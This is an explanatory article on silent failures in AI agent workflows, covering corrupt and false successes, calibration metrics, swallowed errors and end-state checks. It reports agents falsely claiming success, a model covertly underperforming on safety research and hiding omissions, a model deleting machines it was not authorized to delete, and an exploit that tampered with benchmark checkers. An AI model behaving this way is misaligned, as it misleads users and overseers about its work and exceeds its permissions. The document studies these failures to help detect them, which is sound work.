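# Silent failure in AI agent workflows: finding skipped steps and unreliable outputs, and using confidence estimates for each step

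## What a silent failure is, and the terms needed to discuss it

A failure is *silent* when no usable signal of it reaches the person or program relying on the result. Software has always had silent failures, but they have become more pressing with AI agents. An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and reading what they return. When it stops, it writes a closing message, which may be the only part of the work its user reads.

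Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. The workflow has six steps: read the customer's request, find the order, check whether the order is eligible under the shop's policy, compute the amount, issue the refund, and tell the customer. One day the agent skips the eligibility check but completes the other five steps, and tells the customer that everything is settled. No program crashes, and the shop may or may not have lost money, depending on whether the order was eligible.

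Each of the six items is a *step*, a unit of the workflow with its own local goal. The goal of the eligibility step is to judge eligibility correctly, whatever happens to the refund afterwards. A *run* is one execution of the workflow, from the request to the closing message, and its *trace* is the record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The trace of the run above contains a call to the order database and a later call to the payment service, with no policy lookup between them.

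The model writes out the call it wants to make to the payment service, and ordinary code around the model, the *harness*, executes the call and passes the result back. The harness can therefore block a call, or alter the call or its result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a harness that withholds a suspect value from the model. The *environment state* is what is true in the database, the files or the accounts after the run, regardless of what the agent has written about it. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

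### Four ways a run can end

We can classify how an agent's run ends by whether the environment is in the state the task called for and whether the agent's report is true, both about the result and about how the agent reached it.

| | The report is true | The report is untrue |
|---|---|---|
| **The end state is right** | True success: the agent checked an eligible order, issued the refund and reports this | Corrupt success: the order was eligible, but the agent never checked and reports the workflow as complete |
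| **The end state is wrong** | Honest failure: the agent could not issue the refund, and tells the customer so | False success: the agent announces a refund of which the payment system has no record |

The run with the missing eligibility check could belong to either box on the right, even though the agent's actions are the same in both cases. If the order happened to be eligible, the run is a corrupt success. If the return period had expired, the shop's accounts now contain a refund that its policy forbids, and "everything is settled" is a false success.

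The term corrupt success comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which applies it to runs that reach the correct final state while violating a mandatory constraint, such as by bypassing an authorization. The paper distinguishes a trajectory, the log of which tools the agent called and with what parameters, from a procedure, which also covers how those calls fit the policy and what the agent told the user. A log can show the right tools in the right order even though the agent quoted the customer a refund rule that does not exist. If an agent skips a mandatory check and openly admits it, the run is still a corrupt success because the agent broke the rule, but it is not a silent one.

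*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides good evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. It ran 14 frontier models three times each on 47 simulated worlds, built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, graded the outcome and the procedure separately. To grade the procedure, it checked at every action whether the agent had the necessary permission and evidence. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached all required outcomes, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule on the way, including 164 in which the agent lacked a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed every check in only 52.5%.

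Some broken rules are less serious than acting without a patient's consent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in customer-service runs that already had a perfect outcome score, and in 449 of the 723 instances it found, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself when the rules required a calculator tool. Those 11 are much closer to the refund workflow, where a wrong sum at the fourth step becomes a wrong payment at the fifth. A count of corrupt successes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers.

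False success poses a different danger because both the customer and the company believe the matter is closed, whereas a crash or a refusal gives somebody a reason to investigate. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, quotes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database showed no such refund. An honest failure, such as a message that the agent cannot apply the refund and is transferring the case, also leaves the customer without the money, but somebody knows the problem exists. In two of the three customer-service domains that Advani studied, close to half of all failed runs ended in false success.

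Advani also points out that corrupt and false successes do not overlap, because the end state is right in a corrupt success and wrong in a false one. Checking only the end state, for example by querying the payment database, can therefore expose a false success but will miss every corrupt one. The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. When Advani sorted failed runs by the wording of their closing messages, 361 of 1,730 did not clearly fit either false success or honest failure.

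### The output that was nearly a guess

A run can also end in the best box by luck. Suppose the customer has two recent orders for similar shoes and the request doesn't specify which pair. The agent slightly favors one and passes on its order number. Every later step receives a well-formed number with no record of the uncertainty, and uses it as if it were certain.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a name to the loss of information about uncertainty between components. Before it acts, a model may divide its belief among several options, but the interface passes only its choice to the next component. A near-tie and a confident decision can therefore produce the same tool call, with nothing to distinguish them downstream. A complete tool call or a neatly filled field makes the problem worse because it looks as if it has already been checked.

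If the agent picked the right shoes, none of the four boxes shows a problem. The shop still could not treat this order number more carefully than one the agent was sure of, and over many runs some of those near-ties will be wrong. The order number lacked a *flag*, a mark that a step or run needs a second look before anyone uses its result. The agent could also have *abstained*, which means giving no answer or taking no action, and saying so. Here it could have asked the customer.

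### Why ordinary monitoring misses all of this

Software teams monitor their systems through a few standard signals. A program returns an exit code when it ends, with zero meaning success. A web service answers each request with an HTTP status code, where 200 means success and codes in the 400s and 500s mean errors. Programs also record unexpected conditions in an error log. These signals show whether the software ran without errors. In the refund run, every call the agent made succeeded, and the call it never made produced no exit code, status or log entry.

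Engineers knew about silent failures before AI agents existed. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, classifies a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit error and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Most tools in common use don't test end to end. As *FailureAtlas* (2026) explains, they record a success when a request returns 200 within an acceptable time, even if some component dropped the user's message on the way and the model's answer is made up.

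The agent often can't detect a silent failure any better than the monitor can. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial search service the same query with different spellings of one filter. The service returned 28,417 results for "vp" and none for "vice_president", which isn't in the vendor's vocabulary. Both responses had status 200 and no error field. Similarly, an agent that searches for an order and gets an empty list may be unable to tell whether the order doesn't exist or the service failed to interpret the query. The agent's own mistakes can also go unreported. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without an error but omit a required filter, sometimes alongside a written explanation in which the agent claims to have applied it.

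*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a case study of a personal-assistant agent in continuous use. It documents 22 incidents in eight weeks, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing through most of them. About 70% of the silent failures were found because a person reading the output noticed something odd. Wu included only incidents that had a phase in which every automated indicator was green, so this share leaves out failures that the tests caught immediately. The study covers one system and cannot give a general rate, but it shows that failures can go unnoticed for two months while thousands of tests pass.

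Cloud engineers call the underlying pattern a gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines it as a situation in which at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The paper calls this mismatch differential observability. In its plainest example, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends a regular heartbeat signal still works, so the failure detector reports the server as healthy while the client gets no answer. Nothing triggers a repair until the observer also notices the problem. The paper recommends measuring something close to what the application experiences, for instance by sending test traffic between servers and timing it. For the refund agent, that would mean looking for the payment where the customer would look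 for it.

The analogy understates the problem with agents, because a client of a stuck server knows that something is wrong, while the refund customer has a reassuring message. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for cases in which the model turns an error into believable content. In one case, a logging bug had saved an HTTP error page where the news items should have been. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest.

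### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A step can be checked only if there is something to compare its result against. The payment database shows whether a refund exists, but no table records which pair of shoes the customer had in mind. When a step can't be checked, its success can only be estimated. *Step confidence* is the estimated probability that one step achieved its local goal. A *run forecast* is an estimate, made during a run, of the probability that the whole run will succeed.

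Confidence estimates can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an estimator is calibrated, 80% of the outputs it rates at 80% are right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) express calibration as $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the estimator gives, where $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones.

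Suppose 80 of 100 order lookups found the right order. A forecaster that gives every lookup a 0.80 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help find the 20 errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the same example with 0.7 in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Similarly, *Forecast verification*, JWGFVR's guide to judging weather forecasts, cites clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as a forecast of high quality but little value.

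Three measures recur in the research. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $N$ outputs into $M$ bins by their confidence, compares the share of right outputs in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

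$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong output in which the right output has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states, so giving every output the same confidence results in an AUROC of 0.5, the value for chance. A perfect ranking scores 1.

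Two more forecasters give confidence estimates for the same 100 lookups. The first assigns 0.95 to 80 of them, of which 76 are right, and 0.20 to the other 20, of which 4 are right. The second splits the lookups into the same two groups but assigns them 0.99 and 0.60.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 or 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
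| 0.99 or 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The constant forecaster ties for first place on ECE, and the overconfident one comes last. But the overconfident one is much more useful for finding the 20 wrong orders, because its lower group contains 16 of them. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. Any rescaling that keeps the ranking leaves AUROC unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) observes, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.60 here means a one-in-five chance of being right.

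The Brier score depends on both properties. In a standard decomposition, it equals a reliability term (the calibration error, squared), minus a resolution term (how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall average), plus a term for the difficulty of the cases, which is 0.16 in all three rows. The constant forecaster scores zero on both reliability and resolution. The other two share a resolution of 0.09, but the overconfident one has a reliability term of about 0.03. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert stress that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.60 with 0.20 turns the overconfident forecaster into the good one. Relabelling cannot improve the constant forecaster's resolution, because it gives every case the same value.

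Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins. All three measures also require knowing whether each output is right or wrong, which is often hard to determine for a step in the middle of a run. Agent builders cannot count on the model's supplier to have measured calibration for them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

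## How a workflow comes to look finished when it is not

When the refund agent reports that everything is settled but never checked eligibility, the fault may lie in the model, a tool, or ordinary code. The fix depends on which one failed. A better model won't help if the harness discards an error before the model receives it. If the model detects a problem but leaves it out of its report, improving the harness won't fix that.

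### Steps that never run

The personal-assistant system that Wu studied has about 40 scheduled jobs. One of them, a new daily analysis, never ran. Its developers had written, tested, registered and deployed it, but nobody had added the line to the computer's schedule that would start it, a last step that depended on someone remembering. A job that never starts writes no log, so there was no error to find. Three small bugs in the checking code also hid the omission. One of them could make the code report success even when the computer had rejected the change to the schedule.

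A missing step can produce what looks like a research finding. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes a memory system at IBM that lets an agent write down lessons from its past runs and read them later. On one code path in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, the system never wrote any lessons. A 50-task evaluation found that memory had no significant effect, and the team discovered only later that the memory had never grown. After the repair, CUGA with GLM-5.3-Flash completed 93.2% of its tasks with memory and 87.8% without. With GPT-4.1 the difference was still within the noise, so the bug may not fully explain the original result.

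The model can also stop a step partway through and treat it as complete. One of IBM's test agents had learned from earlier runs to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. It used 20 as the limit, but the service's default was 5. Because 5 is less than 20, the agent stopped after the first page and missed the remaining results. Every call in such a trace succeeds. A refund agent that searched a customer's orders this way could mistakenly tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. Jayaram and colleagues reworded the lesson by hand, instructing the agent to set the page limit explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty.

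Omissions were also the most common type of silent failure in a study of agents that repair insecure code. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are software packages that organize one or more models into a working agent. All seven used GPT-4o-mini. Of the 1,030 valid traces, 252 ended in code that passed the available functional checks but looked suspicious in a later security analysis. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 82 of the 170 (48.2%), the agent left out a security measure that the task called for. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it built a defense that an attacker could get around.

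In one of the omissions, the agent was supposed to fix code that built a system command from a user's input, which lets an attacker insert commands. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. The repair looked like work on the right problem in the right place, so someone skimming the changes might well have approved it.

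Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among several agents, usually including a reviewer. In 31 of these four frameworks' 115 failures, the most common pattern, the planner left the security requirement out of the plan, the engineer implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved the result. This pattern shows that a reviewer who checks work against a plan is likely to miss whatever the plan omits. The sample contains only flaws that survived to the end, so it cannot show how many others the reviewers caught. A second framework would often have been a poor check as well, since 107 of the 170 failures came from tasks on which at least three frameworks left or created the same type of vulnerability. This may be because the frameworks shared a model, but their shared prompts and tasks could have had the same effect.

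The 170 cases do not give a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the later tasks to find rare or unclear patterns, used a single older model, and counted only security flaws.

An agent with more steps to complete has more chances to skip one, but demanding runs also produce other kinds of failure. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces from three models by hand and named fragile execution under load as one of four recurring patterns. This pattern includes malformed tool calls, endless loops and inconsistent recovery from errors. These failures are visible in the trace, so they are weak evidence about silent omissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, one such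 model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Neither finding shows whether agents skip a larger share of their steps as runs get longer. The wording of the task may matter as much as its length. In 22 of the omissions that Bai and colleagues found, nothing in the existing code pointed to the missing control, so the agent would have had to infer it from the purpose of the task.

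### Errors that ordinary code hides

Sometimes a step fails with a clear error message, but the surrounding software discards it. While testing their memory system, Jayaram and colleagues sent requests to a GPT-5-class model with the temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero. The model does not accept that value, so the service rejected each request with HTTP status 400, but the harness caught and discarded the error. Every task was counted as failed after exactly one call to the model, and the run ended with a plausible-looking log. Anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model. The team now recommends requiring a minimum number of model calls per task, stopping the run and reporting any unexpected error, and checking that the memory store grows.

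A workflow can also report an error without its cause. An evening digest in Wu's system failed two days in a row with "502: Bad Gateway", a generic message meaning that one server received a bad response from another. The cause was that a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included this explanation, but each of the three programs that relayed it passed on less of it, and the alert that reached a person didn't show what to fix.

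Code that checks for failures can also fail silently. In the same system, a summary function counted checks with the status "fail" but ignored those with the status "error", so the audit could report that every rule held when some of its checks had crashed. Another 67 checks did nothing for months because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field, found an empty string, executed it and recorded a pass. The fault was discovered when somebody deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check did not report it. Wu now requires this test, called sabotage validation in the paper, for every new check.

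The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days and involved a backup to an external disk. macOS was denying disk access to both the scheduled jobs and the diagnostic tools meant to explain the failure. The tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as normal. Wu's tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

In all of these cases, an error occurred somewhere and was then lost. A tool can also return a wrong result with a success status, as the search service did when it found nothing for "vice_president", so the harness never receives an error.

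### Errors that the model turns into a story

An error message can also reach the model as if it were data. The invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, one of the incidents that Wu calls fail-plausible, began with one malformed character. A nightly job was using a model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then look for themes across them. The character cut a request short, and a server rejected it with a 400 error. The job's logging function wrote to the same output channel that the next program read as data, so the store of signals filled up with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". When asked to find a theme in these lines, the model came up with trouble at a platform. Sending the log messages to a separate channel, which took a change of a few characters, kept them out of the data.

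Wu documents three more incidents of this kind. In one, a monitoring alert ended up in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model replied with instructions for changing a macOS security setting. In another, the model read a list of papers relevant to the user's project, inferred that the project had shipped, and announced a made-up release. In the third, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a fallback script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded a model as the author. The review looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

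The models in these incidents continued fluently from whatever they received, as their training prepares them to do. Wu therefore treats fabrication mainly as a fault of the system around the model. The main defenses are to keep error text out of data channels, remove alerts from the chat history, and label where each piece of context came from, with instructions not to invent facts as the last layer. After these changes, the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92% in the affected job. For the refund agent, error text from a failed call to the order database must never appear in the field where an order belongs.

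### Why thousands of checks missed these failures

Wu sorted the 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | An older command shell disarmed a monitor's own alarm |
| The code rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
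| A program swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | The digest that failed with "502: Bad Gateway" |
| A model or fallback script produced false content | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Nobody carried out an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | The daily job that nobody scheduled |

The parts were mostly simple. Long silences occurred where two parts interacted and no test covered the combination. In one incident, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in what it took to be a notes file, but the runtime reserved that filename for control signals. Any text in the file made the model reply with only an acknowledgment code, which another program then removed from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed.

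Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks in place before each one could have caught it. They could have prevented none of the incidents, though they gave a partial early warning in two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that kind of thing. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would at least largely block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

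The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because Wu's collection could not include failures that the checks prevented. The 87% is a hindsight judgment by the people who built the checks. Some more direct evidence suggests that lasting protection takes more than one repair. Two days after somebody added a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool left out the same line in eight others. By the end of the study, no failure had recurred once an automatic scan was checking the whole code base for it.

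Most of the failures were discovered after someone reading the output made a remark such as "this digest looks shallow." Wu then set aside half an hour a week to use the product without writing any code. Each day, a model also reviews the previous day's output. It has found real problems, including one fabrication, but it once reported that a complete text had been cut off.

These figures all come from one system on one computer. Wu, who owns the system, classified the incidents with the AI model Claude, which helped build the system and draft the paper. They used no independent raters. The share of incidents that people discovered may be higher than usual because the owner was unusually attentive. The figures also exclude failures that were still undetected when the study ended, so some failures may well have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

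### Why models guess instead of stopping

Even when every tool works and every error message reaches the model intact, the model may be unable to determine which of two orders the customer means. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it would pick one without indicating uncertainty. The paper addresses both why models make errors and why they don't admit to uncertainty.

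The errors begin in pretraining, in which a model learns the distribution of language from a large collection of text. Suppose we give the model an even mix of valid statements and random errors and use the probability it assigns to each statement to sort one from the other. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some correction terms,

$$\text{rate of errors in generated text} \gtrsim 2\times\text{rate of errors in sorting.}$$

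When facts follow no pattern, a model can't reliably tell true statements from false ones unless the training text covered those facts well. Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

A model could still say "I don't know", but most tests give it no reason to. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing wins at any $p$ above zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. If a wrong answer instead cost $k$ points, guessing would earn

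$$p-(1-p)k,$$

which is positive only when $p>k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

When a test grades only the end state, an agent that honestly reports failure scores zero, the same as one that falsely claims success. An agent that refunds the more likely of two orders will sometimes score a point, while one that stops to ask the customer may score nothing if the test has no customer to answer. Partial credit doesn't necessarily fix this. *WildBench*, a test built from real user conversations, uses a ten-point scale, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that "I don't know" can still score below a fair answer with minor fabrications under its scoring guide.

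Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing models for declining to answer, because a few extra tests for fabrication cannot outweigh all the others. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that such extra tests had not been widely adopted.

An agent can act on a guess. Two more of the patterns in Roig's traces are guessing how a database is organized instead of looking, and replacing something missing with a plausible alternative. Roig studied models from 2025, but newer ones make the same kind of substitution. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports on the model's safety testing, describes a user who had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged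 that unsaved work might have been lost. The deletion commands worked, so ordinary monitoring would have shown a successful cleanup.

### When a model keeps quiet about what it left out

Guessing hides gaps in a model's information. A model may also have information that it took a shortcut or left something out, and not report it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble, but it doesn't always reveal a decision to skip a step.

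OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is about a model doing less work than it could without telling the user. OpenAI researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preconditions and reported nonexistent obstacles. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study.

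To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. IT之家 also gives the results after OpenAI removed certain runs:

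| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to hide reduced help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap comes from runs in which the model voiced a passing doubt and then did less. Open refusals and stated intentions to hide something explain little of it. This makes monitoring harder, because a brief doubt is a much weaker signal than a stated plan. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the report's finding that in most of the sessions that had first raised suspicion, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior.

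Some cases closely resemble a skipped step in a business workflow. In one, a researcher asked Astra to export a dataset that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In OpenAI's internal records, explicit decisions of this kind appeared in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities research tasks. These rates are low, but they include only cases in which the model wrote down its decision.

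The cause is uncertain. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from scores on its work. In certain tests, one automatic grader from that phase scored covertly reduced help higher than both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behavior, but it shows how a scoring system can unintentionally reward a model for doing less without saying so.

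### What developers report about their models' honesty

OpenAI's recent releases show that a model can get better at finishing its work while getting worse at describing it. The GPT-5.6 system card's examples of misaligned behavior include GPT-5.6 Sol deciding to write in an internal research draft that an equation had been "computed and verified". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reported that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra later turned out to be cutting back its work on safety research, and the monitors mostly missed it, so a count of flags is weak evidence about failures that the flagging system can't detect.

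OpenAI decided not to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes failed in tests to report accurately which actions it had and had not performed, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete.

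According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models perform similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In the refund workflow, the agent might pay a refund after a policy lookup times out, then omit the timeout from its report.

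## Checking the agent's claim that it has finished

When the refund agent reports that it has issued a refund, the simplest test is to look for the refund in the payment system. The agent's own report is no substitute, because it can be wrong even when the agent has just looked at the evidence. One browser agent, built on the model Llama 3.3 70B, had to log in to a practice website that replaces its "Login" link with a "Logout" link after a successful login. The agent entered the name and password and clicked the login button, which completed the task. It correctly reasoned that the Logout link showed a successful login, but then clicked the link, which logged it out and brought back the Login link. It then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

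No action failed, and the first half of the agent's report describes the page accurately. A short program exposed the error by looking for the Logout link after the agent had stopped. The tester had chosen this check before the run and never showed it to the agent.

### Reading back the end state

The same check works for a business workflow if someone first writes down what must be true at the end. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox, an environment for testing agents, requires the request to appear on the booking and the support ticket to be closed with the right resolution. It restores the same starting records before each run and lets the agent change them only through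 tools. After the run, it collects the records through a separate channel that the agent never sees.

For the refund workflow, the condition might be that the payment system holds exactly one refund for this order, for the amount the policy allows, and that no other order has changed. The number of refunds matters because an agent that retries after a slow response can issue the refund twice. ThinkingBox compares the whole database with the expected one, so it also catches changes that nobody asked for.

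Microsoft advises against testing for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent can get the right result in another way, such as opening the support ticket before the booking. Some requirements leave no record in the database, such as telling the traveler that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. For these, ThinkingBox uses a language model to answer one narrow yes-or-no question about the closing message.

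The designer of a test knows the right end state in advance, but a shop has to work it out for each request. Ordinary code can compute the allowed refund from the order and the policy, then compare it with the amount paid. If the code only checks that a refund exists, a refund of the wrong amount will pass.

A well-specified end state can expose some skipped steps. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveler who wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveler that the change was done. These runs fail the check because the expected end state is an unchanged booking. Reading back the payment record would also expose a refund on an ineligible order, but not a corrupt success.

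The agent must not be able to influence the check. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output. A shop should therefore query the payment provider directly, with credentials the agent doesn't have, rather than rely on a log or status field that the agent can write to.

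### Counting claims against results

Once each run has both a claim and a checked result, the two can be tabulated. *CodeActionBench* provides a small example with robots. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to control a robot and end each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded, without seeing the checker's verdict. The counts below follow from its percentages, for 75 attempts by each of three systems:

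| | Astra | First Opus system | Second Opus system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and said so | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded without saying so | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Failed but claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed and said so | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed without making a claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

An agent can use up its budget before it makes a claim. Counting these attempts as honest failures would make the agent look more honest than it is, and counting them as false successes would make it look less honest.

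The rate of false success depends heavily on whether it is a share of the agent's failures or of its success claims. Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures (15%), but only 3 of its 57 success claims were false (5%). Published studies mostly report the first figure, which describes how the agent behaves when it fails. A customer who has just read "your refund is on its way" needs the second, which also depends on how often the agent fails.

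### Failed runs that look finished

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Microsoft researchers Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox to measure how much a monitor would miss without reading the database. They wrote 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support, and ran each one 20 times on each of 18 models. For 12 of the models, 79,853 of the 121,680 runs failed the check, and the researchers counted how many of those failed runs showed the outward signs of a finished job.

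| Signs visible without the database | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A closing message marked as done, with no question to the user | 84.9% |
| The same, and at least one tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, and no explicit error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

The database differed from the expected one in 99% of the failures. In 78%, a field held a wrong value, and in 43% the agent had made a change it shouldn't have. A required change was missing in only 25%, so looking for a record that should exist would have missed most of these failures.

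The 67% is not a rate of false success, because an agent that changes one record and then honestly explains that it can't complete the rest could show all three signs. The test is also a weak measure of honesty in general. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the closing message isn't checked, so an agent that leaves the right records but describes them wrongly passes.

A passed check also says less about the next run than one might hope. Microsoft later added Claude Opus 5.5 and published these counts:

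| Model | Share of all runs that passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 |

GPT-5.4 passes more runs than GPT-6 Astra but is much less consistent. Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model in the paper, but solved only 68 every time. If a person reviews every result, an occasional failure may be acceptable. An agent that issues refunds without review needs to be consistent, which the last column measures over only 20 attempts.

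Li and colleagues estimate the chance of 20 successes in a row by raising each task's pass rate to the 20th power and averaging over the tasks. For GPT-5.4 this gives 30.6%, while the count in the table gives 25.2%. The estimate is higher because a task passed 19 times out of 20 contributes $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$ to it but adds nothing to the count.

The check can also serve as a training signal. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, rewarding it only when the final records passed the check. The number of benchmark tasks it completed in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107. Microsoft cautions that such a reward covers only what the checks require, so an agent trained this way has no incentive to respect a rule that the checks leave out.

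### How often agents falsely claim success

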